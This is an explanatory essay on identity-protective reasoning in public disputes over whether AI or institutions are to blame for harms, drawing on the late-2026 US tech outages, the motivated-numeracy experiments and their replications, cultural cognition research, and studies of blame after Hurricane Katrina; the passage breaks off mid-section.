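# Identity-protective reasoning in disputes over whether AI or existing institutions are to blame for harm

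## What it means to blame AI or to blame institutions

When an AI system plays some part in a harm, people often disagree about what to blame. Some attribute the harm mainly to the technology, meaning what it is or does. Others attribute it mainly to institutions, meaning the people, firms, laws or conditions around the technology. Researchers who study public disputes over risk have suggested that disagreements like this come partly from identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence in the way that keeps their beliefs in line with a group they belong to. Even if this explanation is right, either attribution can be correct, and holding one is not by itself a sign of bias.

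### The outages of November 2026

A run of computer failures in the United States shows how quickly people blame AI or institutions, and how much the two kinds of blame can have in common. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, lists one week's failures and the causes each organisation gave. On 1 December, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) testified to Congress that the bad installation of a new router had grounded flights (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

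| Date | What failed | Cause given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams, worldwide | A failed server upgrade, which Microsoft traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | The FAA's network; flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A new router on a flawed fibre-optic line |
| 16 November | Transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
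| 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | A failure during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

People suspected AI early. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) called it "the chief suspect", and *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) described officials having to counter speculation about everything from malicious actors to "unchecked AI". It is harder to say how many people held AI responsible. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, 46% thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure. Suspecting a cyberattack is different from suspecting AI, though the two overlap for anyone who assumes that attackers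 now use AI.

The government and the companies answered that they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Only Microsoft also denied that AI was involved, saying that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

AI was indirectly linked to at least some of the failures. AI models now find large numbers of security flaws in software. Once a flaw is known, attackers can exploit it, so organisations hurry to install a patch, which can break something else. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model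 had exposed.

The evidence for this link is stronger for the NSA than for the banks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that systems had failed to "come back up" after patching. He tied the patching to an October alert about PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, in which AI had helped find serious flaws. For the banks, the evidence comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner and from three unnamed people who described private talks with Congress to The Washington Sun. JPMorgan mentioned only a software bug.

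Journalists covering the Washington Sun's report then assigned blame in opposite ways. Tangermann's headline at Futurism was *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026). Forlini's headline at Fortune borrowed the phrase "a failure of implementation" from Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, who blamed how organisations approve and install fixes. Yet both articles describe nearly the same events, in which AI found flaws, people rushed to fix them, and systems failed as a result.

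### Three questions inside "what caused it"

"What caused it?" can mean at least three things: whether the harm would have happened without the AI, who broke a duty, and what change would best prevent a repeat. Much of this disagreement goes away once people separate these questions.

As far as anyone has shown, the flights would have been grounded even in a world without AI. AI plays no part in the account given by Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator. Technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November, and the router again would not configure properly because of the flaw in the fibre line. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with messages, until radar and communications became unreliable at 17 regional control centres.

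The NSA outage, by contrast, would probably not have happened without AI, because the agency would probably not have been installing patches that week for the PHP flaws that AI helped to find. But whether the agency would have been better off depends on who lacks AI. If only defenders lacked it, the flaws would remain in place and attackers using AI might find them, so the agency would have avoided an outage but risked a break-in. If nobody had it, the flaws would stay hidden from both sides for longer. So even if there would have been no outage without AI, it doesn't follow that AI left the agency worse off.

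Duty is separate from causation because it also depends on a standard of conduct. In *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, Hanson (2026) describes how the parties to the ground stop assigned fault. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Earlier in November, the router's maker had said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, first blamed either contractor error or faulty equipment, and later faulted L3Harris for being slow to find the problem. Bedford said, "I take full responsibility for it." These statements are compatible with nearly the same sequence of events, but they differ over who should have done better.

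The law currently places duties on people and organisations, not software. Anyone who asks who had a duty will therefore almost always name an institution, even if the outcome would have been different without the AI. That institution may well be the AI's developer. People who ask what was different this time will tend to name the AI, because it is new, so two people can take opposite sides before either has looked at any evidence.

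Experts disagreed about whether anyone was at fault over the patches. Shah called the episode a failure. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that it was a phase organisations have to go through, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than letting it collapse. In his view, the patching could have caused the outages without anyone having done wrong.

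Prevention is a separate question, because the best place to intervene may not be where the fault lay. The FAA switched off the function behind the flood on more than 60 other routers of the same make. L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a software change and promised better monitoring. Duffy nearly doubled a funding request, to $50 billion, to replace the old network. Even if the technician was wholly to blame, the best remedy might be a software change that stops a badly installed router from flooding the network, since other technicians will make mistakes. Similarly, someone could blame managers for rushing the patches and still think the most useful step is a better AI tool that reports which other systems a fix will affect.

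### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

Causal contributions to a harm need not add up to 100%, though people who argue about blame often talk as though whatever goes to the institution comes off the technology. Suppose a harm happens only if a technician forces an installation, the fibre line has a flaw, and the backup line cannot cope with the messages. Removing any one of these conditions would prevent all of the harm, so by that measure each accounts for 100% of it, and the three together for 300%. The total looks odd only because shares of money do have to add up to the whole. When a court divides damages among defendants, each dollar one of them pays is a dollar less for the others to pay.

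The total can also come to less than 100%. If two causes are each enough alone, removing either changes nothing, so by the same measure neither accounts for any of the harm. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and something like it may apply to the ground stop. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved, and the network stabilized only after L3Harris had blocked both sites. If the old equipment was so fragile that some router would soon have brought it down anyway, the technician in Arkansas determined little more than the date, and President Trump's complaint that the system is "ancient" comes closer to the underlying cause than any account of what happened in El Dorado. The published facts do not settle this. Even the fibre line's role is uncertain, since L3Harris said that the switch from copper to fibre made an existing clash worse, which would make the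 line an aggravating factor and perhaps not a necessary one.

When an event has several necessary causes, people pick one and call it *the* cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people single out a departure from the normal course of things or a deliberate human act, and treat the rest as background. A fire needs oxygen, for example, but nobody blames the oxygen, because it is always there.

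Which cause people single out then depends on what they consider normal. Jeff Collins, the head of an IT company, told Forlini that AI now finds flaws "at machine speed" while testing and deployment "remain stuck at human speed". A person who considers human-speed testing normal will see a new technology that overwhelmed it. Someone else may accept fast AI as a fact of life and see organisations that failed to prepare. Both have identified a real and probably necessary cause, and they are wrong only if they claim that the other cause did not matter.

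### Identity-protective reasoning

Even when people agree on which question they are asking, they can still read the same evidence differently. To explain this, the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed identity-protective reasoning, which they call identity-protective cognition. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion steers how people reason. In this case, they want to reach conclusions that keep them in good standing with their own group.

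The proposed mechanism starts when a factual belief becomes a mark of group membership. Most beliefs never do. People can infer little about a neighbour from an opinion of fibre-optic cable, but Americans can infer a good deal about how someone votes and who their friends are from a view about climate change.

Once a belief carries that meaning, a person can lose more by being disloyal than by being wrong. One person's opinion about a national risk has almost no effect on the risk. Let *p* be the chance that this person's opinion changes what the country does, *L* the person's own loss if the country gets it wrong, and *D* the person's loss from disagreeing openly with friends, family or colleagues. In purely selfish terms, the person is better off holding an accurate but unwelcome belief only if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. If *p* is one in ten million and *L* is $10,000, which are invented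 but plausible numbers, *p* × *L* is a tenth of a cent, a smaller loss than one tense evening with the in-laws.

In the last step, people handle evidence accordingly. They look for it where they expect to find support. They accept a study they like at a glance but search one they dislike for errors, and they more readily call someone an expert if that person agrees with their group. People can do all this unconsciously, and intelligent people can do it too, since being good at finding errors makes it easier to reject unwelcome studies. This may even be sensible for the individual, but if everyone reasons this way, a society can fail to agree on facts that matter to all its members.

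The mechanism has limits that help show when to suspect it. It should be weak where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. For the engineer who approves a patch at a bank, *p* is close to one, and the engineer will have to deal with the consequences of a wrong belief about what the patch will break. The mechanism should be absent where no group has yet taken a side. On 11 November 2026, neither Republicans nor Democrats had a position on Microsoft's servers, so people who judged that outage on the first day were not defending a party line about it. At most, they could have been defending their group's general attitude to AI, big companies or government, if it already had one. A belief held out of loyalty can still be true, if the group happens to be right.

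### Douglas and Wildavsky on choosing dangers

The idea that group life shapes what people fear is older than Kahan's work, and it concerned blame from the beginning. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set it out in *Risk and Culture* (1982), starting from the premise that no society can attend to every danger, so each has to select some. They argued that societies select dangers partly for their size and partly because those dangers let them hold somebody to account, and that whom they hold to account depends on how they are organised.

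Their best-known example is the Lele, a people of what was then Zaire, among whom Douglas had done fieldwork. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and much else, but they worried most about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on wrongdoing, often by a powerful elder. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that all these dangers were real, and that the Lele had focused on the ones that supported a moral complaint.

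They then applied the same reasoning to the United States, where fear of pollution and nuclear power had grown sharply since the 1960s. They contrasted the "centre" of American society, its markets and large hierarchical organisations, with a "border" of voluntary groups committed to equality. Such groups cannot easily order their members about, so, they argued, the groups hold together by pointing to an outside threat, ideally one that can be blamed on big business and big government. Many readers understandably found this unfair to environmentalists, because they had explained the alarm but done little to examine whether it was justified. A group's motive for blaming industry is no evidence that industry is innocent, and the same applies to people's motives for blaming AI or for blaming something else instead.

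### The two worldview scales and what they predict

Douglas sorted societies by how tightly a group binds its members and how much rank and role dictate what a person may do. Kahan and colleagues turned these two dimensions into survey scales for individuals. In their research programme, cultural cognition, they argue that people's views of risk follow their cultural worldviews, or preferences about how society should be ordered.

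One scale runs from hierarchy to equality. Respondents say how much they agree with statements like "wealth should be more evenly spread" or "the push for equal rights has gone too far". The other scale runs from individualism to community, with statements about whether government interferes too much in people's lives or should sometimes protect them from themselves. Each person's positions on the two scales place them in one of four broad types. Critics dispute how much the scales add to an ordinary measure of left and right.

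The prediction for industrial technology is fairly definite. People who favour equality and community already see commerce as a source of inequality and selfishness, so they should be quick to see danger in its products and to blame a technology and its makers together. People who favour hierarchy and individualism should resist that conclusion, because their individualism makes them wary of arguments for restricting markets and their belief in hierarchy makes them wary of accusations against the people in charge. After an accident, they should prefer explanations that spare the industry, such as a careless operator or a meddling regulator.

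AI fits this scheme badly because the theory puts a technology and its makers on the same side, while disputes about AI often depend on separating them. An egalitarian worldview is consistent with fearing AI as another reckless product of big business, but also with thinking that talk of dangerous machines helps big business avoid blame. The worldviews at the other end of the scales also allow mixed positions. An individualist may defend AI as a product of free enterprise and still fear what a government could do with it. A person who values established authority may admire the firms that build AI but dislike a machine that takes decisions away from officers, doctors and managers.

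"Institutions" also covers more than one target. In the ground stop, somebody who distrusts government could blame the FAA and its outdated network, while somebody who distrusts corporations could blame L3Harris. Both would be blaming institutions. The scales would probably be better at predicting *which* institution a person blames than whether that person blames an institution or the technology.

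### Rival explanations

Identity-protective reasoning also has competitors, and each could produce a split over AI without it.

- Prior beliefs: a person who already thought AI dangerous, or government computers decrepit, can quite reasonably read an unclear outage in that light.
- Elite cues: people may adopt the position that a party leader or other prominent figure signals, as when Trump called air traffic control "ancient" or Warner said that AI was outrunning our ability to manage it.
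- Material interest: a contractor, a router maker and a transport secretary each stand to lose money or office if the fault is theirs.
- Values: two people may agree on every fact and still differ on whether avoiding a possible break-in is worth a certain number of outages.
- Definitions: a person may or may not count it as "caused by AI" when humans botch a patch for a flaw that AI found.

These explanations overlap in practice. A party leader's remark is a cue, but it is also evidence for anyone who trusts the leader, and it can turn a belief into a mark of group membership. News reports and one-off polls about the outages cannot separate the explanations, because they do not record what the same people believed beforehand. Researchers could learn more by showing people identical evidence, keeping their personal stake the same, and changing only which group a conclusion seems to belong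 to. If people are reasoning to protect their identity, their interpretation of the evidence should shift.

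## Experiments on how group identity affects the reading of evidence

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on this question, in which 1,111 American adults looked at a small table of numbers and said what it showed. The paper had circulated since 2013, and its most striking claim was that political division is widest among the people who are best with numbers.

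Researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of why people keep disputing well-supported facts. One is that many people cannot follow the evidence, in which case those who can should agree more. The other is identity-protective reasoning, in which case people who are better at following the evidence may disagree more.

The polling firm YouGov recruited the subjects and ran the survey online in April and May 2013. Subjects reported their party and ideology, which the researchers combined into one score running from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. They also answered nine word problems that measure numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. The average subject got 3.7 right.

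### A table that misleads at first glance

Some subjects read about an imaginary trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They saw how many patients got better or worse in two weeks, with the cream and without it. The table below has the numbers from one version. Subjects did not see the last column, which shows the answer.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
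| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Most people read such a table in one of two quick ways. Some look along the top row, see that 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. But rashes also clear up by themselves, so the top row means little without the results for untreated patients. Others look down the first column and compare the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did. But 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, so more users than non-users would have recovered even if the cream were useless.

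The right comparison is between the shares of each group that got better. Among users the share was 74.8% (223 of 298), and among non-users it was 83.6% (107 of 128), so people who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both quick readings would give the wrong answer, and 59% of all subjects got it wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Other subjects saw the same four numbers presented as counts of cities, grouped by whether they had banned carrying concealed handguns and whether crime went down or up the following year. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for some subjects, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. In the gun-ban version, the swap determined whether the correct answer was one that Democrats tend to like or one that Republicans tend to like, without changing the arithmetic.

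On the skin-cream problem, politics made no difference to whether people answered correctly, but numeracy did. Among the more numerate half, 48% answered correctly, and the figure reached 75% only in about the top tenth. On the gun-ban problem, 57% of the top tenth answered correctly, and politics made a large difference. Kahan and colleagues found that at low numeracy (three word problems right), partisans who should have welcomed the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans who should have disliked it. At high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points.

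The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when they liked the correct answer. Highly numerate Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to see that crime had risen under the ban, and highly numerate Democrats were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to see that it had fallen. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the difference was 3 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, both within the margin of error. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the quick reading. Less numerate people may be just as keen to reject an unwelcome reading, but they cannot find the error in it. Researchers call this pattern motivated numeracy.

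The evidence for the most distinctive part of this explanation was thin. The 20-point difference between the 45-point gap and the 25-point gap had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. About a tenth of the subjects, roughly 110 people, got seven or more problems right. Perhaps half of them saw the gun-ban problem, and that half was split again by party and by version of the table. The headline figures come from a statistical model of the whole sample, which only partly makes up for these small numbers.

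### What happened when others repeated the experiment

People seem to read a table more accurately when its result suits their politics, although not every experiment has found this. It is far more doubtful that the effect is stronger in numerate people.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that it grew with numeracy. When they made people consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, more numerate people were better than others at choosing a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, published a guest post disputing that the study was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters reported that they had replicated the original result with 1,596 people.

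In 2020 the published replications still seemed to favour Kahan. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, counted four successful ones, including an Australian one about climate change. Their own experiment, on 746 mostly British people, replaced the gun ban in Kahan's experiment with a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalisation. People's answers followed their worldviews, but this tendency was no stronger among more numerate people. But Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 subjects, and with fewer than half that number they could easily have missed a real difference.

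Kahan's side had also argued that replications failed because they relied on small convenience samples that do not represent ordinary Americans. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested a larger sample of 3,000 people and still found no general tendency for political division to grow with numeracy, though other researchers have classed their results as mixed.

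Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel built on a random sample of the US population, which one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough. Each person saw a table that used Kahan's numbers and covered one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

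People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when its result suited their politics than when it did not. More numerate people also did better, and numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome results as with welcome ones (interaction = 0.002, p = 0.94).

On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the advantage from a congenial result was 19 points for people of below-median numeracy and 2 points for people above the median, the opposite direction from Kahan's finding. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.089). The difference on taxes was in Kahan's direction but about as uncertain (p = 0.069), so neither topic deserves much weight alone. The drop from 25 or 45 points to 9.3 does not show that the effect itself has shrunk that much, because Kahan and colleagues compared people some way to the left with people equally far to the right on a single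 heated topic, while Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over five topics.

More recent experiments have not restored support for the claim about numeracy. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 Americans the skin-cream and gun-ban problems and found no reliable sign that numeracy widened the division between left and right. When they showed the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length instead of in a table, which made the proportions visible, accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped about as much on skin cream as on guns, so the table, rather than politics, caused much of the difficulty.

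Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether the political bias would weaken if the problem were easier. In two experiments, people read a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for Islamic extremism, and again did better when the correct answer suited their ideology. When the researchers showed them the same table a second time, instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People apparently accept an unwelcome answer more readily when they can see it than when they have to work it out, but evidence about who is to blame for an outage rarely comes with the percentages already calculated.

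### People may be relying on what they already believed

Even a clear link between politics and wrong answers would not prove that people were protecting an identity. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans similar tables in October 2020, just before a presidential election. The topics included masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment. Despite the timing, Democrats and Republicans read the tables alike.

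One table, which the researchers intended to be politically neutral, compared how often COVID-19 and flu patients had a dry cough. Half the versions showed more coughing with COVID-19 and half showed less, but 86% of people answered "more". Since no party has a position on dry coughs, people presumably answered "more" because they had heard that COVID-19 makes you cough.

Something similar may have happened in the original experiment. After allowing for politics and numeracy, people were about 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the gun ban was associated with rising crime. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this and suggested that many people of all political outlooks thought a ban would not work.

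Prior beliefs and politics usually go together, which makes them hard to tell apart. A Democrat who misreads a table that counts against gun control may be defending the group, or may have believed for years, on whatever grounds, that gun control reduces crime. It is often reasonable to let such a belief influence how one takes new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct way of combining the two:

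posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a bank's payments fail after an AI tool installs a patch, and two customers, Ana and Ben, each think it 50% likely that the tool malfunctioned. The maker then publishes a report that clears the tool. Ana thinks the maker is fairly honest. Ben thinks a company with nothing to hide would probably keep quiet, while one in trouble would rush out a report.

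| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a report if the tool malfunctioned | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of such a report if it did not | 90% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/3 | 2 |
| Belief that the tool malfunctioned, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Belief that the tool malfunctioned, after the report | 25% | 67% |

Ana and Ben both start with odds of 1, or 50%. Ana multiplies by 1/3, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Ben multiplies by 2, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Both apply the rule correctly to the same report, but they end up 42 percentage points apart. Even if Ben had thought the report worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1, he would have stayed at 50%, 25 points above Ana.

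Neither Ana nor Ben wanted a particular answer. But someone who later heard Ana cite the report and Ben dismiss it might well accuse them of biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence that fits one's view and finding fault with evidence that does not. One of them may be wrong about the company, since following Bayes' rule does not prevent a person from starting with a false belief about whom to trust.

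The subjects in the table experiments had a simpler task than Ana and Ben, because the researchers asked what the numbers showed, not whether the ban really worked. In principle, beliefs about guns have no bearing on arithmetic. But some subjects may have answered the wrong question, and others may have had a decent reason to consult their beliefs because they did not trust their own arithmetic.

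Suppose a woman is 80% sure that any study of gun bans would find less crime, and she reads tables like this one correctly 60% of the time. She reads this table as showing more crime. Her reading multiplies her prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "less crime" by 0.4/0.6, which leaves them at about 2.7 to 1, so she should be 73% confident that she has misread the table. If she read such tables correctly 90% of the time, that figure would be 31%, and she should trust her reading.

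If self-doubt were the main explanation, political division would shrink as people became more numerate and as the tables became easier. Adding the percentages did shrink it in Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments. But numeracy made no difference to it across Stagnaro and colleagues' five topics, so self-doubt cannot fully explain the division either.

### Separating loyalty from belief

To isolate the effect of identity, an experimenter has to hold fixed each person's prior beliefs about the question, their trust in the source, the difficulty of the evidence and what they stand to gain from an answer. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual designs fail to do this. Swapping the column headings in a table of results changes both whether the result suits a Democrat's loyalties and whether it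 agrees with what that Democrat already thought likely. They extend the objection to the role of intelligence in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020). If people who reason well rely more on their existing factual beliefs, they will look more partisan even if they are no more loyal to their party than other people are.

One partial remedy is to keep an argument the same and change who appears to make it, as Kahan and colleagues did in an experiment on the HPV vaccine. Readers' trust can still change with the speaker, since people may honestly consider someone who shares their values a better guide to the facts.

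The other remedy is to ask people beforehand what they believe and control for it in the analysis. When Stagnaro and colleagues did so, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. The small drop is probably the best evidence so far that prior beliefs don't fully explain the effect of politics.

The 8.1 could still be too high, because survey questions measure beliefs crudely and the effect of whatever they miss can be mistaken for an effect of identity. It could also be too low. In a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote, Kahan describes the wish to agree with one's group as a "third variable" that shapes both a person's prior beliefs and the weight they give to new evidence. If some Republicans think gun bans are useless *because* other Republicans think so, subtracting the effect of that belief also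 subtracts part of the effect of identity.

This is a fair point, but it would explain away almost any result. A person who grew up in a rural county where most households had guns and crime was low might have Republican friends and honest doubts about gun bans without either having caused the other. To find out how often identity comes first, researchers would have to follow people over time and see how they form their beliefs, which a ten-minute experiment cannot do.

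Yu and Opfer think prior beliefs mostly explain people's answers. In their data, numerate people's answers depended more on their prior beliefs. This was true even for the skin cream problem, since 57% of the people who saw it had leaned towards thinking a new cream would make a rash worse. If that held up, it would revive a version of motivated numeracy based on prior beliefs instead of group loyalty.

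But they had not planned this analysis, and some results are strange. People read the skin-cream data correctly 37% of the time when it agreed with their beliefs and 61% of the time when it did not, the reverse of what favouring one's own beliefs should produce. Stagnaro and colleagues, with more than twice as many subjects, found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to distinguish motivated reasoning from other processes among the field's open questions.

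### Whether worldviews add anything to left and right

Kahan and colleagues used party and ideology in the numeracy experiment partly so that other researchers could compare results. They reported that their two worldview scales gave a stronger version of the same pattern. Critics doubt that the scales deserve their central place in the theory. They argue that the scales explain little of the variation in what people fear, and may explain even that little only because they measure ordinary political views. Agreeing that "wealth should be more evenly spread", for example, expresses a political view.

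In the 1990s, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had already criticized the explanatory power of an older set of scales from Wildavsky's circle. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) compared the older kind of scale with Kahan's and found problems with both. The statements did not group together as the theories require. For instance, statements meant to measure fatalism grouped with Kahan's statements about community. The scales predicted risk perceptions only modestly, though somewhat better among people who knew more about politics.

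A modest correlation can still matter. In Yu and Opfer's sample, political outlook and belief about gun control had a correlation of 0.24, so outlook accounted for only about 6% of the variation in belief. But if a country were half left and half right, and half of all its people thought gun control raises crime, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that 62% of one side thought so and 38% of the other. That gap is enough to make the question a partisan issue, even though political outlook would be a poor basis for guessing what any one person thinks.

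Kahan accepts that worldviews overlap with ideology. *Politically nonpartisan folks are culturally polarized on climate change*, a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's site, calls it "silly" to argue over which of them really causes polarisation, since both are ways of measuring the same hidden disposition. For Kahan, the only question is which measures it better, and he favours the worldview scales because they explain more of the variance. They also reveal divisions over climate change among people with no strong party leaning, whom a political scale would place in the middle.

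The claim that worldview scales and party labels measure the same disposition is a reasonable defence of the scales, and researchers can check it one issue at a time. But if the claim is true, a result from the worldview scales is no evidence that people's idea of a good society, as distinct from their party, shapes what they fear. The distinction matters most for a new technology, because people could divide over it by worldview before any party leader has spoken about it.

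Other critics have challenged the theory's prediction that, if people bend evidence to fit their worldview, telling them that scientists agree about climate change should push opposing groups further apart. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) reports an experiment on 6,301 Americans, about half of whom received that message. Among those who did, the average estimate of how many climate scientists agree rose by nearly 17 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point in the control group. Their own belief that humans are causing climate change also rose, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

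On average, van der Linden and colleagues saw no backfire anywhere on the political spectrum. Identity evidently does not stop people from learning an unwelcome fact, though it might still slow them down. The researchers think both cultural and cognitive factors probably influence what people believe.

### How much identity explains

If half of all people read a table correctly, an effect of 9.3 points means that about 55% of the side that likes the result will read it correctly, compared with about 45% of the other side. Party gaps on disputed facts are often much wider, so most of such a gap probably has other causes, such as differences in news, trusted sources or experiences. Small biases could add up over years of reading, which an experiment with one table cannot measure. They could also disappear when people have a reason to get the answer right, and participants in these experiments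 had little to lose by misreading a table about imaginary cities.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that people who reason well are more biased towards their group's views. American partisans with more education or scientific knowledge often disagree more about climate change and nuclear power than partisans with less, but people can disagree widely without being badly biased. Those who follow politics closely know better what their party thinks and read more of what their own side writes, and either could widen the disagreement even if they reasoned as well as anyone. In the largest test on a representative sample, more numerate people interpreted more data tables correctly, including those whose results they had reason to dislike. An expert's skill at reasoning is therefore not a good reason to dismiss their view as rationalisation, whether they blame AI or the company that used it.

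## Whom people blamed after Hurricane Katrina and mass shootings

Most studies of cultural cognition measure how large people think a risk is, which reveals little about whom or what they would blame for a harm. People who share a fear can still disagree about what to do. *Fear of Mass Shootings and Gun Control Sentiment* (2025) is a survey of 1,674 Americans aged 18 to 29, most of whom worried about mass shootings. Among Republicans and men, greater fear went with stronger opposition to gun control, according to *For young Republicans and men, fear of mass shootings fuels opposition* (Petrova, 2025). Fear may lead some people to want fewer guns around and others to want a gun for protection.

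After Hurricane Katrina and several mass shootings, researchers asked people directly whom or what they blamed. The Katrina research is about which officials people blame. The research on shootings is closer to disputes about AI because a technology is one of the things people can blame.

### Party labels and Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005, Katrina flooded most of New Orleans after the levees failed, and help came slowly. Republicans ran the federal government, while Democrats ran Louisiana and the city. The following May, Malhotra and Kuo surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults for *Assigning Blame* (2006). They asked people to rank seven officials by how much each was to blame for the deaths and damage. Each person saw the officials' parties, their job titles, both or neither.

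In the results, published in 2008, party labels led people to put more blame on officials of the other party. Job titles made people's judgements more principled. People who saw them relied more on what each official had been responsible for, and the titles moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction. They had this effect even though they added little information. "Governor" beside a name, for example, mostly reminds the reader that this person could call out the state's National Guard.

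The experiment was small, averaging about a hundred people per group. Ranking also forces people to treat blame as a fixed quantity, since they can't move the mayor up without moving someone else down. Every option was an official, so the rankings don't measure how many people mainly blamed the storm or the levees.

In February 2007, Malhotra and Kuo asked 1,015 adults how responsible three officials were for leaving the country vulnerable to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Party labels again made Democrats and Republicans disagree more. One of the officials was Alan Greenspan, who ran the central bank and had no duty to stop terrorists, so people who blamed him more after learning his party could hardly have been judging how well he did at preventing attacks.

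People also seem to use information about blame selectively. Lyons and Jaeger (2014), in *When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party*, had people read an invented news story about a state that failed to balance its budget and had its credit rating cut. They varied which party held power and whether a spokesperson for a rating agency blamed one side. Without the spokesperson, people blamed a governor of their own party about as much as one of the other party. When the spokesperson blamed the governor, people blamed a governor of the other party much more than one of their own.

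These results are compatible with the effect of job titles in the Katrina experiment. People of both parties accept a job title as a fact and can draw their own conclusion from it. A spokesperson who gives a verdict states the conclusion for them, so readers who dislike it can decide that the spokesperson is wrong.

Federal officials also tried to direct the blame by saying that help was slow because Louisiana had failed to ask for it. People who followed the news closely were more likely to believe that this failure had caused much of the delay, and the pattern was strongest among Republicans. They may have taken their cue from the officials, but people who follow the news also learn more facts.

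### Loyalty or a belief about competence

Party labels could also affect blame through prior beliefs. If a Democrat already thinks that Republicans run government agencies badly, learning that the head of a failed agency is a Republican gives the Democrat some reason, though perhaps a poor one, to suspect that official more.

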